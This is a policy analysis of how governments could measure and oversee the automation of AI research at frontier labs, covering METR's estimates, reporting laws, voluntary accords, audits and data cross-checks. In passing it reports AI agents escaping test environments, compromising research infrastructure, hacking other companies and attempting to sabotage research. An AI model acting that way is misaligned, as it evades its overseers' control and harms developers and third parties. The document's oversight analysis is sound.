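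A one-time jump can also be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year, then trains one unusually large model that adds another ten points at once. It gains 25 points that year, about 1.7 times its usual pace, but returns to 15 the next year. If the trend itself had become steeper, the yearly gain would have stayed above 15.

Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump, since it scored far above the Opus models before it. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways to test this. A jump alone does not fit the data, as METR also found, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The figure rises to 1.69 if the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, which allows time for the model to affect research. dprkay tentatively thinks the pace has now roughly doubled,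 but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

These are informal fits to a few points with wide error bars, and dprkay admits that the pattern could be noise. METR's own range includes them, so they do not refute METR. But they use the same public data and would put Anthropic below its threshold for much of the year.

In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that AI tools have brought practical gains but objects to extrapolating them, because faster engineers still have to wait for chips, power and clean data to test their ideas. This objection is reasonable against forecasts of endless acceleration but weaker against METR's estimate, because the index measures finished models, whose development time already included any such waits.

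Most of the doubts are about how large the acceleration is and what caused it. Nearly all the estimates, including the sceptics' own, show Anthropic moving faster than before, though the difference is small at the bottom of METR's range. On the public evidence, the chance that the pace has doubled is roughly even, and how much AI contributed to the acceleration is less certain still.

### What it would take to repeat the investigation

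Two and a half people working for 11 weeks comes to 27.5 person-weeks. At that rate, examining five developers twice a year would take 275 person-weeks a year, or about six full-time staff. Any large government could afford that, but it would have more trouble getting the data and finding people able to interpret it.

The investigators would need scores for every major model, released or not, with the date staff first had access to each. The scores would have to go back to before AI contributed much, so that the ratio has a reliable baseline. They would also need headcount and training compute by area, to rule out other causes, and interviews to learn what the data don't cover. A single year of records would not be enough, since METR's baseline alone covers 19 months.

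Public models cannot fill the gap. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change in the pace.

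The work also requires judgement that few people have. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature, because the companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check. She was writing about losing control of AI, but the same problem arises here. METR had no agreed standard like the ones accountants use to check a company's books, so it had to choose its own measure and baseline, then weigh evidence that both it and Anthropic's researchers found ambiguous.

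AI companies want to hire the people who can do this work, as the job offer to a member of METR's team illustrates. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators require expertise and rule out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. A government that wanted both expertise and independence would probably have to pay well and restrict moves between its team and the companies it examines.

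An outside investigation would have one advantage over METR if it could examine several developers at once. With OpenAI's internal scores and compute records from 2024 and Anthropic's from 2025, investigators could see whether the two accelerations followed the same change in training. They could also check how each company prepares its models for benchmarks to find out whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better estimate.

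## Reporting duties in law and voluntary agreements

METR could examine Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A government that wanted the same records from every frontier developer would need a legal right to them, which the main American and European laws don't provide. Those laws require developers to report on large training runs, dangerous capabilities and accidents. A regulator might learn something about AI research automation from those reports, but only if a developer happens to mention it.

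### The American rule of 2023

The first American reporting duty came from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed that October. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company that was using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, or planned to, had to keep the federal government informed about the training, safety test results and the protection of the model's weights.

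The order also covered anyone with a cluster of chips in a single data centre with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. They had to report the cluster's location and computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s. Running at 30% of their peak, these chips would need about 39 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The reports on clusters would have been more useful for detecting automation than the reports on training runs, because small experiments and research agents need chips but don't appear on a list of large runs. The government would have had firm totals for the biggest sites, which Epoch AI now has to estimate from power capacity and press reports. The reports still wouldn't have shown how a developer divided a cluster between research and customers. A developer with 60,000 H100s at each of three sites would have had no cluster to report.

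In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun collecting this information, and in September the department proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on large training runs and clusters, including those they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, which could cover anything relevant to a model's safety or to national security. The department could therefore have asked how many experiments AI agents had designed, but the proposal did not require it to.

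The proposal never became a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct.

Two months later, METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) urged the new administration to prepare to require reports on training runs and deployments above a certain scale. It separately recommended measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their research. METR was right to treat these as different tasks, since a government could have a complete list of large runs and still not know whether people or AI did the research behind them. No federal rule has since required either the reports or the measurements.

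### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip prices and speeds assumed earlier, training on that scale costs about $18.5 million, a tenth of the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

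Both the Act and California's law count a model's cumulative training compute. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model passes even the American threshold of 10²⁶, although neither stage does so alone. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also count compute spent on generating synthetic training data. The total therefore includes some of the compute that existing models use in helping to develop new ones, but it doesn't show how much.

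Developers must also keep technical documentation on each model and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It covers the model's design, the training data and how the developer obtained them, training time, compute and energy use. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California's transparency reports are public, whereas the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators. Reporting to regulators rather than the public should make developers more willing to include sensitive details. But the documentation describes a finished model. If agents ran 3,000 experiments to arrive at its design, the developer could describe the design accurately without mentioning the agents.

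The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time of the model's release, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Signatories should consider a model's ability to automate AI research, among other capabilities, when they look for risks.

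Several developers may send the AI Office their models' scores on tests of research skill, though the best models already score near the maximum on many of these tests. The Code doesn't require developers to report how much of their own research their models do.

The Act is weakest on unreleased models. It applies to models on the EU market and exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model which only its researchers use falls outside the Act, even if it does most of their work. The Code partly covers such models, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development.

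These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's summaries of internal use

California's law, SB 53, is more relevant here because it explicitly covers models that a developer uses internally. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year, publish a report with each new model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency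 Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

How much a summary would reveal depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Faster research is not on the list, so a developer whose models had tripled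 the pace of its research could truthfully report a low catastrophic risk without mentioning the speedup.

A developer could still discuss automation when arguing that the risk is low. Its safety framework has to cover the danger that a model gets around oversight during internal use, so it might describe what its agents do, what they may do without approval and how it monitors them. This would be some of the most useful evidence any government receives. However, the developer can easily leave it out of a summary, just as Anthropic left its central estimate of its speed-up out of the public version of its August risk report. SB 53 does not oblige developers to include such a figure.

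The public will not see the summaries. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators amended *SB 53* to remove assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and make the summaries confidential. The bill also exempts the summaries from the state's Public Records Act. Confidentiality probably makes developers more candid, but it prevents outside researchers from pointing out what a summary lacks. The Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, must find any gaps by itself.

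The same list of changes includes a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion works out to $1 million about every eight minutes. The law also excuses false statements a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which would cover most honest disputes about whether a measured speed-up was 1.8 or 2.2.

Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If that framework commits the developer to act once AI doubles the pace of its research, the state can enforce the commitment and would have a reason to request measurements of that pace. But a developer can avoid this by putting the threshold in a separate voluntary policy.

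California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026) argues that how the state applies the present law is also likely to affect other governments. California could publish a template for the internal-use summaries with a line for AI's share of research work. Developers might object that the law doesn't require the figure, but the regulator could at least see who left the line blank.

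### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

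The shorter deadline matters for accidents but makes little difference to monitoring automation, because a steady rise in the research that agents do is not an incident, however fast it happens. The new office may be more useful in the long run, since a financial regulator is used to regularly asking companies for figures and comparing them.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could comply with such duties without measuring how much of its research is done by AI.

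### The White House accord

The newest federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out much of the hardware that frontier developers use, did not sign.

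*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

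The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
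| A public timetable for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) | End of January 2027 |

The accord's published terms name cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways, but not research automation. The White House statement of 3 December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also describes the controls in terms of alignment and unexpected access to systems. At a company where agents run the entire training loop, an auditor could confirm that all of these controls work and never mention the agents' role.

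The accord's reference to "capabilities" is broad enough to include skill at AI research. A company could therefore put tests of that skill, or even records of its use, into the minimum standards due on 31 January, and the auditor would then have to check them. This is probably the quickest way to bring automation into an American audit. But the standards are internal, so each company would decide whether to include it.

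Even if an audit covered automation, the government might not learn the results, because the auditors report to the board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing it and that Trump called it "morally binding." According to Stan, no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

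Some auditors want stricter terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for the profession, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from people whose firms do this work and would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper rivals. Their concern is still reasonable, because if six auditors each chose their own measure and baseline, as METR did, their results could be impossible to compare.

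The task force is planning a separate reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's 120-day period began on 15 October, so it ends on 12 February 2027. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

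Incident reports can reveal automation by accident. When OpenAI disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July, outsiders also learned that agents had enough access to do so. But incident reports are a poor measure of how much research is automated, because a developer with a few badly supervised agents might file more of them than one whose agents did all of its research and never misbehaved.

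### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Individual companies have also made promises. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which he described as an experiment. The commitment is unusual because it directly, if briefly, restricts the automation of AI research.

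Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps to the 14-day wait. The wait ends before most models are public, and a cloud provider can't distinguish a research agent from any other program that uses the same model. An investigator with Anthropic's internal usage logs could look for requests from capabilities teams' accounts during a new model's first 14 days.

Suppose the list contains three doubtful cases. A safety researcher used the model to fix a training library that every team shares. An engineer had it write practice problems that might be used to train the next model. An older agent, working on a capabilities experiment, sent it a single question. The logs would record all three, but someone would have to read the sessions and apply Anthropic's definition of capabilities research to decide whether any of them broke the promise.

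The starting date matters just as much. The 14-day wait has no effect if it begins when training ends and the company always spends three weeks testing a model before giving it to researchers. It delays the research by two weeks if it begins when most employees get access. METR used the date of that wider access in its assessment, so Anthropic already records it.

The METR team that now has access similar to an employee's could probably check whether the promise is being kept. A government currently has no right to see the logs, so it would have to rely on either METR's account or Anthropic's.

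### Bills that would require more

Several proposals would make such limits compulsory, but none is law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar considers a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement to be a priority for the next Congress.

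A ban on recursive self-improvement would need far better data than any current law provides. Officials would have to define "little or no" human work between one model and the next, then measure the human work at each developer. A pause on large training runs would be easier to monitor, though developers could still run thousands of smaller experiments.

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the proposal that bears most directly on the training loop. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would limit the share of compute that developers use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports the bill because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than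 a year away, but he expects some very good objections to its main provisions.

A limit on research compute would require developers to report how they divide their chips, and compliance could depend heavily on how the law defines research. The hypothetical developer described earlier had 200,000 chips and used 110,000 for training, experiments and evaluation, 30,000 for internal inference and 60,000 for customers. If the limit were 60% of all compute, the developer would comply at 55% if internal inference didn't count as research, but would break the law at 70% if it did. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to label its agents' work as something other than research, so the state would need access to the underlying logs as well as the totals.

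A limit on speed would be even harder to enforce. Estimates of Anthropic's pace vary so much with the analysis that a legal limit would probably lead first to a dispute over method.

Legislators introduced SB 27 alongside other bills, including AB 1, which Mowshowitz sees as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should originally have been. Congress could block all of them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced, called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If Congress passed such a law without an equivalent federal duty, California might lose its summaries of internal use, and no American government would have a legal right to anything similar.

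### What each instrument would reveal

The table compares the instruments by the data they would give a government or, for voluntary commitments, anyone outside the company. Securities filings are treated separately because they cover costs for the whole business.

| Instrument and status | Training runs | Compute split | Headcount | AI's share of research work | Measured acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
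| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | No, only totals for large clusters | No | No | No |
| US Commerce proposal of 2024 (never final) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, every quarter | Only if officials asked | Only if officials asked | Only if officials asked | Only if officials asked |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Compute for each model | No | No | No, but possibly test scores | No |
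| California's SB 53 (in force) | Indirectly, through reports on new models | No | No | Only if a risk summary mentions it | Only if a risk summary mentions it |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Indirectly | No | No | Not required | Not required |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | No | No | Not in the published terms | Not in the published terms |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (voluntary) | No | No | No | No | No |
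| California's SB 27 (proposal) | Probably | Needed to enforce it | No | Needed to enforce the delay | Needed for any speed limit |

Chan and colleagues consider four records the most promising for confidential reporting to governments: the split of compute by use, the capital share, AI's part in major decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Developers already have most of the data for the first two, so a government could add them to an existing quarterly report with little extra work. To measure acceleration, a government would need to make a separate request for the kind of internal scores and dates that METR used.

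## Secrecy and ways to get data in spite of it

Developers would resist handing over internal scores or a quarterly breakdown of how they use their compute, and some of their reasons are good. But most of those reasons are much stronger objections to publishing the data than to sharing it with a government that keeps it confidential and can check it against other records.

### What developers withhold and why

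AI companies usually keep their research secret because of competition. A finding that took months of experiments may fit into one sentence, such as which mix of practice problems keeps a large training run stable, and a rival that learns it can skip the experiments. American law treats such knowledge as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, so a company that discloses it carelessly can lose its legal protection as well as its lead.

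Companies also guard the software around their models. In late March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked source code for a "harness," a program that connects a model to an application. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) describes the huge effort Anthropic's staff then made to limit the damage, although a harness contains neither a model's weights nor the results of the research behind it.

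Security is a stronger argument against publishing some records. A list of what agents may do without approval would show an intruder which actions nobody checks. Chan and colleagues point out that a summary, such as a statement that agents cannot change production code on their own, gives away less. Privacy matters too, because software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen also processes her private messages. A listed company may break securities rules if it tells some investors before others that its research has doubled in speed.

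Other secrecy mainly protects a company's reputation. A company has a reason not to disclose that its AI systems had tried to sabotage experiments, because the news could undermine confidence in its products. Governments therefore have a reason to ask about such incidents.

A developer willing to share such figures may still not want to go first. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this a collective action problem, since a company that shares them alone could help its rivals and attract regulators. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers directed and checked them.) A rule that applied to every frontier developer at once would remove much of this disadvantage.

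### The most sensitive records

Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each of their 14 metrics would be for a company to share.

| Sensitivity | Records |
|---|---|
| Low | Test scores on research tasks; staff surveys about productivity |
| Low to moderate | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether checks catch sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency; how researchers spend their time |
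| Moderate | Capital share |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI output; attempts by AI to subvert research; headcount and performance; permission lists |
| High | Split of compute by use; AI's part in major decisions |

Companies are most willing to share test scores and staff surveys, but the best models have saturated many of the tests, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Data on how companies divide their compute and what part AI plays in their decisions would reveal far more about what happens inside the training loop, but companies are less willing to share it. Records of how researchers spend their time are informative and, if the categories are broad, only low to moderate in sensitivity, so a government that expects companies to resist its other requests might start with these records.

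The ratings are judgements, and companies don't always act on them. Anthropic published some figures on its compute allocation in September 2026, even though this kind of data is rated in the highest category. A percentage for a single week reveals much less than a quarterly series for every team.

### The retreat from publishing training compute

Developers used to be more open about the size of their training runs. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's training compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the compute, hardware and model size, citing competition and safety. According to Chan and colleagues, many frontier developers stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024.

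Those figures would help explain why progress has sped up. Published compute figures for every Claude model would let outsiders check METR's finding that training compute does not account for Anthropic's acceleration.

### Would disclosure help rivals?

Disclosing detailed, recent data could plausibly speed up competitors. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, OpenAI's 2024 compute split would have been useful to Anthropic at the time. Anthropic could have learned from a sharp rise in the share for post-training where to focus its research, but not how to do the training. By late 2025 the figure would have been of very little use. Researchers who change jobs probably carry more useful knowledge between companies than these percentages could.

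The argument for secrecy is weaker when reports are confidential. Drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their manufacturing methods, and bank examiners read the internal files of competing banks. American federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic also show that a developer can open much of its research data to an outsider when it wants to.

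Confidentiality can fail, however. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and got company announcements before the public did. A single collection of research data from all the frontier developers would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The risk of a breach is a good reason to collect totals and percentages instead of code or experimental results, but it doesn't justify collecting nothing.

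### Reasons to report too little or too much

Chan and colleagues warn that a developer has a reason to understate how much of its research is automated if it expects automation to bring new rules. Employees also have a reason to understate it, since a manager may not want to admit that she signed an AI system's recommendation without changing it.

Investors and job applicants give companies the opposite incentive. A company whose research seems about to speed up sharply can raise money on better terms and hire people who want to be there when it does. Frontier developers also sell coding agents, so publishing a high figure for their own use of these agents helps advertise them.

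Outsiders can find it hard to tell which motive a company is acting on. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be Anthropic and OpenAI's heavy spending rather than concern about safety. A company in that position might stress how fast its research was going to make a financial decision look cautious.

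A company can also mislead with accurate numbers. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners rethink their assumptions once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own ratings for August 2026, Claude led 26% of the research and development work and did at least large parts of more than 90% of it. The company could report either figure, depending on whether it wanted to appear above or below the threshold.

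Governments could use these opposing incentives by requiring developers to give investors and safety regulators the same figure, calculated in the same way. An inflated figure could then lead to investor lawsuits and extra safety duties, while an understated one could hurt the share price and lead to a penalty for misreporting.

### Confidential reports and industry-wide totals

Regular confidential reports would give a government the most complete data, because developers could include records that they would never publish. A quarterly form could cover chip-hours by use, research headcount, the capital share and the number of major decisions in which managers adopted an AI recommendation unchanged. The main weakness is that developers would be reporting on themselves. Having a named executive sign the form could deter false reports, since knowingly making a false statement to the federal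 government is a crime, but developers could still honestly disagree about what counts as research.

Governments could also publish industry-wide totals, which protect individual companies only if the totals cover enough companies. In a hypothetical case, a government publishes the total number of chips that three developers use for internal inference.

| Developer | First quarter | Second quarter |
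|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Birch | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| Cedar | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| **Published total** | **60,000** | **120,000** |

The public learns that the total has doubled and may assume that the whole industry is automating quickly, though two of the developers have barely changed. Birch can learn much more by subtracting its own 21,000 chips, which leaves 99,000 for Alder and Cedar combined. If satellite images and power data show that Cedar has at most 15,000 chips of any kind, Alder must be using at least 84,000 for internal inference. The same subtraction for the first quarter gives Alder at most 40,000, so Birch knows that Alder's use has more than doubled in three months.

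If Cedar published its figure, Birch could work out Alder's exactly. Publishing the median would be no safer, because the median of three figures is always one company's figure, here Birch's 21,000.

Statistical agencies handle this problem by withholding totals that one company dominates. A government could also round the totals or publish them a year late. With so few frontier developers, it would have to use such measures often, and it would still need each company's own figures to see which was accelerating.

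The American government already collects R&D costs and staff numbers from businesses in a compulsory annual survey. But the law allows it to use the data only for statistics, so a safety regulator could not look up a particular developer's answers.

### Auditors with access

An auditor can read logs inside the company and send the government only the results, so the raw data never has to leave the building. The auditor can trace a sample of experiments back to whoever designed them, which no reporting form would show. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run standardised staff surveys, so that the answers are comparable between developers.

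Auditors often get only the access a company allows, and expertise can't make up for missing access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) credits the UK's AISI with "immense technical expertise" but reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on AISI's findings. An audit of automation could go wrong in a similar way if the auditor sampled agent sessions in October and the company moved its researchers to a new agent platform in November. The results would then describe a system that was no longer in use.

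A government could choose the auditor itself and have a second firm repeat part of the work. It could also require the auditor to send it the full findings even when the public gets a redacted version, as happened with METR's assessment.

### Subpoenas and other legal demands

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic for documents or testimony. Mowshowitz supports the idea and wants Congress to see METR's full assessment and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know.

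A subpoena is much stronger than a letter, which a company can answer selectively or ignore. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Committees have already subpoenaed a frontier developer on another subject. MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) describes a demand for the company's messages about content moderation.

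Congress would learn the most from a subpoena that named specific documents. At Anthropic, these could include the private version of the August risk report, the forecasts METR saw for a future model, and the estimates behind the warning to investors that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold. Executives would also have to answer questions under oath, which is one of the few ways to find out how much they rely on AI when making major decisions.

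But a subpoena gives only a snapshot, and it covers only documents that already exist, so Congress can't use one to make a company start measuring something. A developer that feared subpoenas might even stop calculating how fast its research was going, so lawmakers would need to combine subpoenas with a duty to keep certain records. Companies also have reason to worry about leaks, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over what they reveal in the chamber.

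Developers may also fight such demands. In a 2025 copyright case, Anthropic asked a judge to stop music publishers from questioning its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from publicly disclosing data the company had taken from pirate libraries. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fights to Shield CEO, Piracy Data in AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Anthropic argued other employees had more relevant knowledge. The company could make a similar argument to a committee that wanted to question Amodei about compute.

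Federal agencies have their own powers to demand information. On 26 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC can also order companies to answer its questions in writing, without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their investments and partnerships.

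Such an order, unlike a subpoena, could require a developer to calculate its split of compute. The FTC would have to connect the request to competition or consumer protection, which shouldn't be difficult if a few companies are using private models to pull ahead. Speed is a bigger problem. The FTC's staff took a year to publish their findings from the 2024 orders, and a developer moving at twice its old pace would make two years of progress in that time.

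### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that nobody outside knew to ask about. In September 2026, Anthropic insiders' warnings that AI could end humanity alarmed many in Congress (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). But a general warning doesn't measure how much AI research is automated, and staff at the same company can sincerely disagree about what is happening. The researchers METR interviewed gave different explanations for Anthropic's faster progress. A whistleblower can probably help a government most by telling it which records to request, for example by naming an internal dashboard and the team that runs it.

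Whistleblower protection depends on the employee's job and what she reports. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself, to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the job scheduler would probably not be covered, even though she might know better than anyone how many experiments AI agents had started. Rapid automation of AI research also falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

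An employee who reports her company would have better protection if it had misled its investors. American securities law protects people who report suspected violations to the SEC, and when penalties exceed $1 million, the SEC pays them 10–30% of the money it collects. For example, an employee could report that a listed developer had greatly exaggerated how much of its research is done by AI. She would get less help if the company had understated the figure to a safety regulator and told investors nothing about it.

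Employees also have money at stake. Piper reported in 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Without a rule against such agreements, another developer could use similar terms to keep former staff quiet.

### Interviews and public traces

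Journalists and researchers can collect some evidence without any legal power. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, TIME, October 2026) described one such effort as a rare look at how AI companies are working towards self-improving AI. Researchers at these companies may tell an interviewer which tasks they no longer do themselves, and an outsider can compare their accounts with job advertisements, papers and conference talks.

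Interviews are better for learning what people think about automation than for measuring it. The newsletter The Attack Surface summarises interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is useful evidence of concern among experts, but it doesn't show how much of any company's research AI does. People who know the figures are often bound by confidentiality, and those who agree to talk may be unusually worried or enthusiastic. Sarma and colleagues expect outside estimates of automation to be "far less reliable" than monitoring by the developers.

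### Checking one record against another

A developer that files a false report has to keep it consistent with records that others hold. Suppose Alder's agents used 90,000 chips in the second quarter, but Alder told the government that they had used 30,000, the same as before. Suppose it also reported 150,000 chips for training and experiments and 120,000 for customers, for a total of 300,000. Officials could compare the report with three other kinds of record.

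| Record | What it shows | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Alder rented 360,000 chips | The other 60,000 are spares |
| Power use | The data centres drew 500 megawatts | Busy chips use more power than officials assumed |
| Payroll and job advertisements | Research staff grew 5% and advertisements halved, though Alder reported twice as many experiments | The experiments were simpler |

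Power use can test the claim about spares. If a busy chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and an idle one draws 0.4, then 300,000 busy chips and 60,000 idle ones would draw 444 megawatts. The actual draw of 500 megawatts implies that about 356,000 chips were busy, so hardly any were spare.

This result depends heavily on the estimated power draw of a busy chip. If the true figure were 10% higher, 312,000 busy chips would explain the 500 megawatts, and Alder's answer would be nearly right. Officials would have to measure the power draw at Alder's own sites before accusing it of anything.

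The hiring data support the same conclusion as the bills. Alder ran twice as many experiments with 5% more researchers, or about 1.9 times as many per researcher. More help from agents would explain this. Alder reported that its agents used no more compute than before, but more efficient inference could have let them do more work on the same chips, so the hiring data are suggestive at best.

This evidence wouldn't prove that Alder had lied, because its staff might have forgotten a cluster that a subsidiary rents, which would explain both the bills and the power. But officials could then pick a week at random and request the job records for the missing 60,000 chips. If the chips were running an unreleased model for the research teams' accounts, they belonged under internal inference, and the correct figure for that category was 90,000.

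The same method can expose companies that exaggerate their automation. A start-up that told investors its agents did nearly all its research would have trouble explaining a small cloud bill and many vacancies for research engineers.

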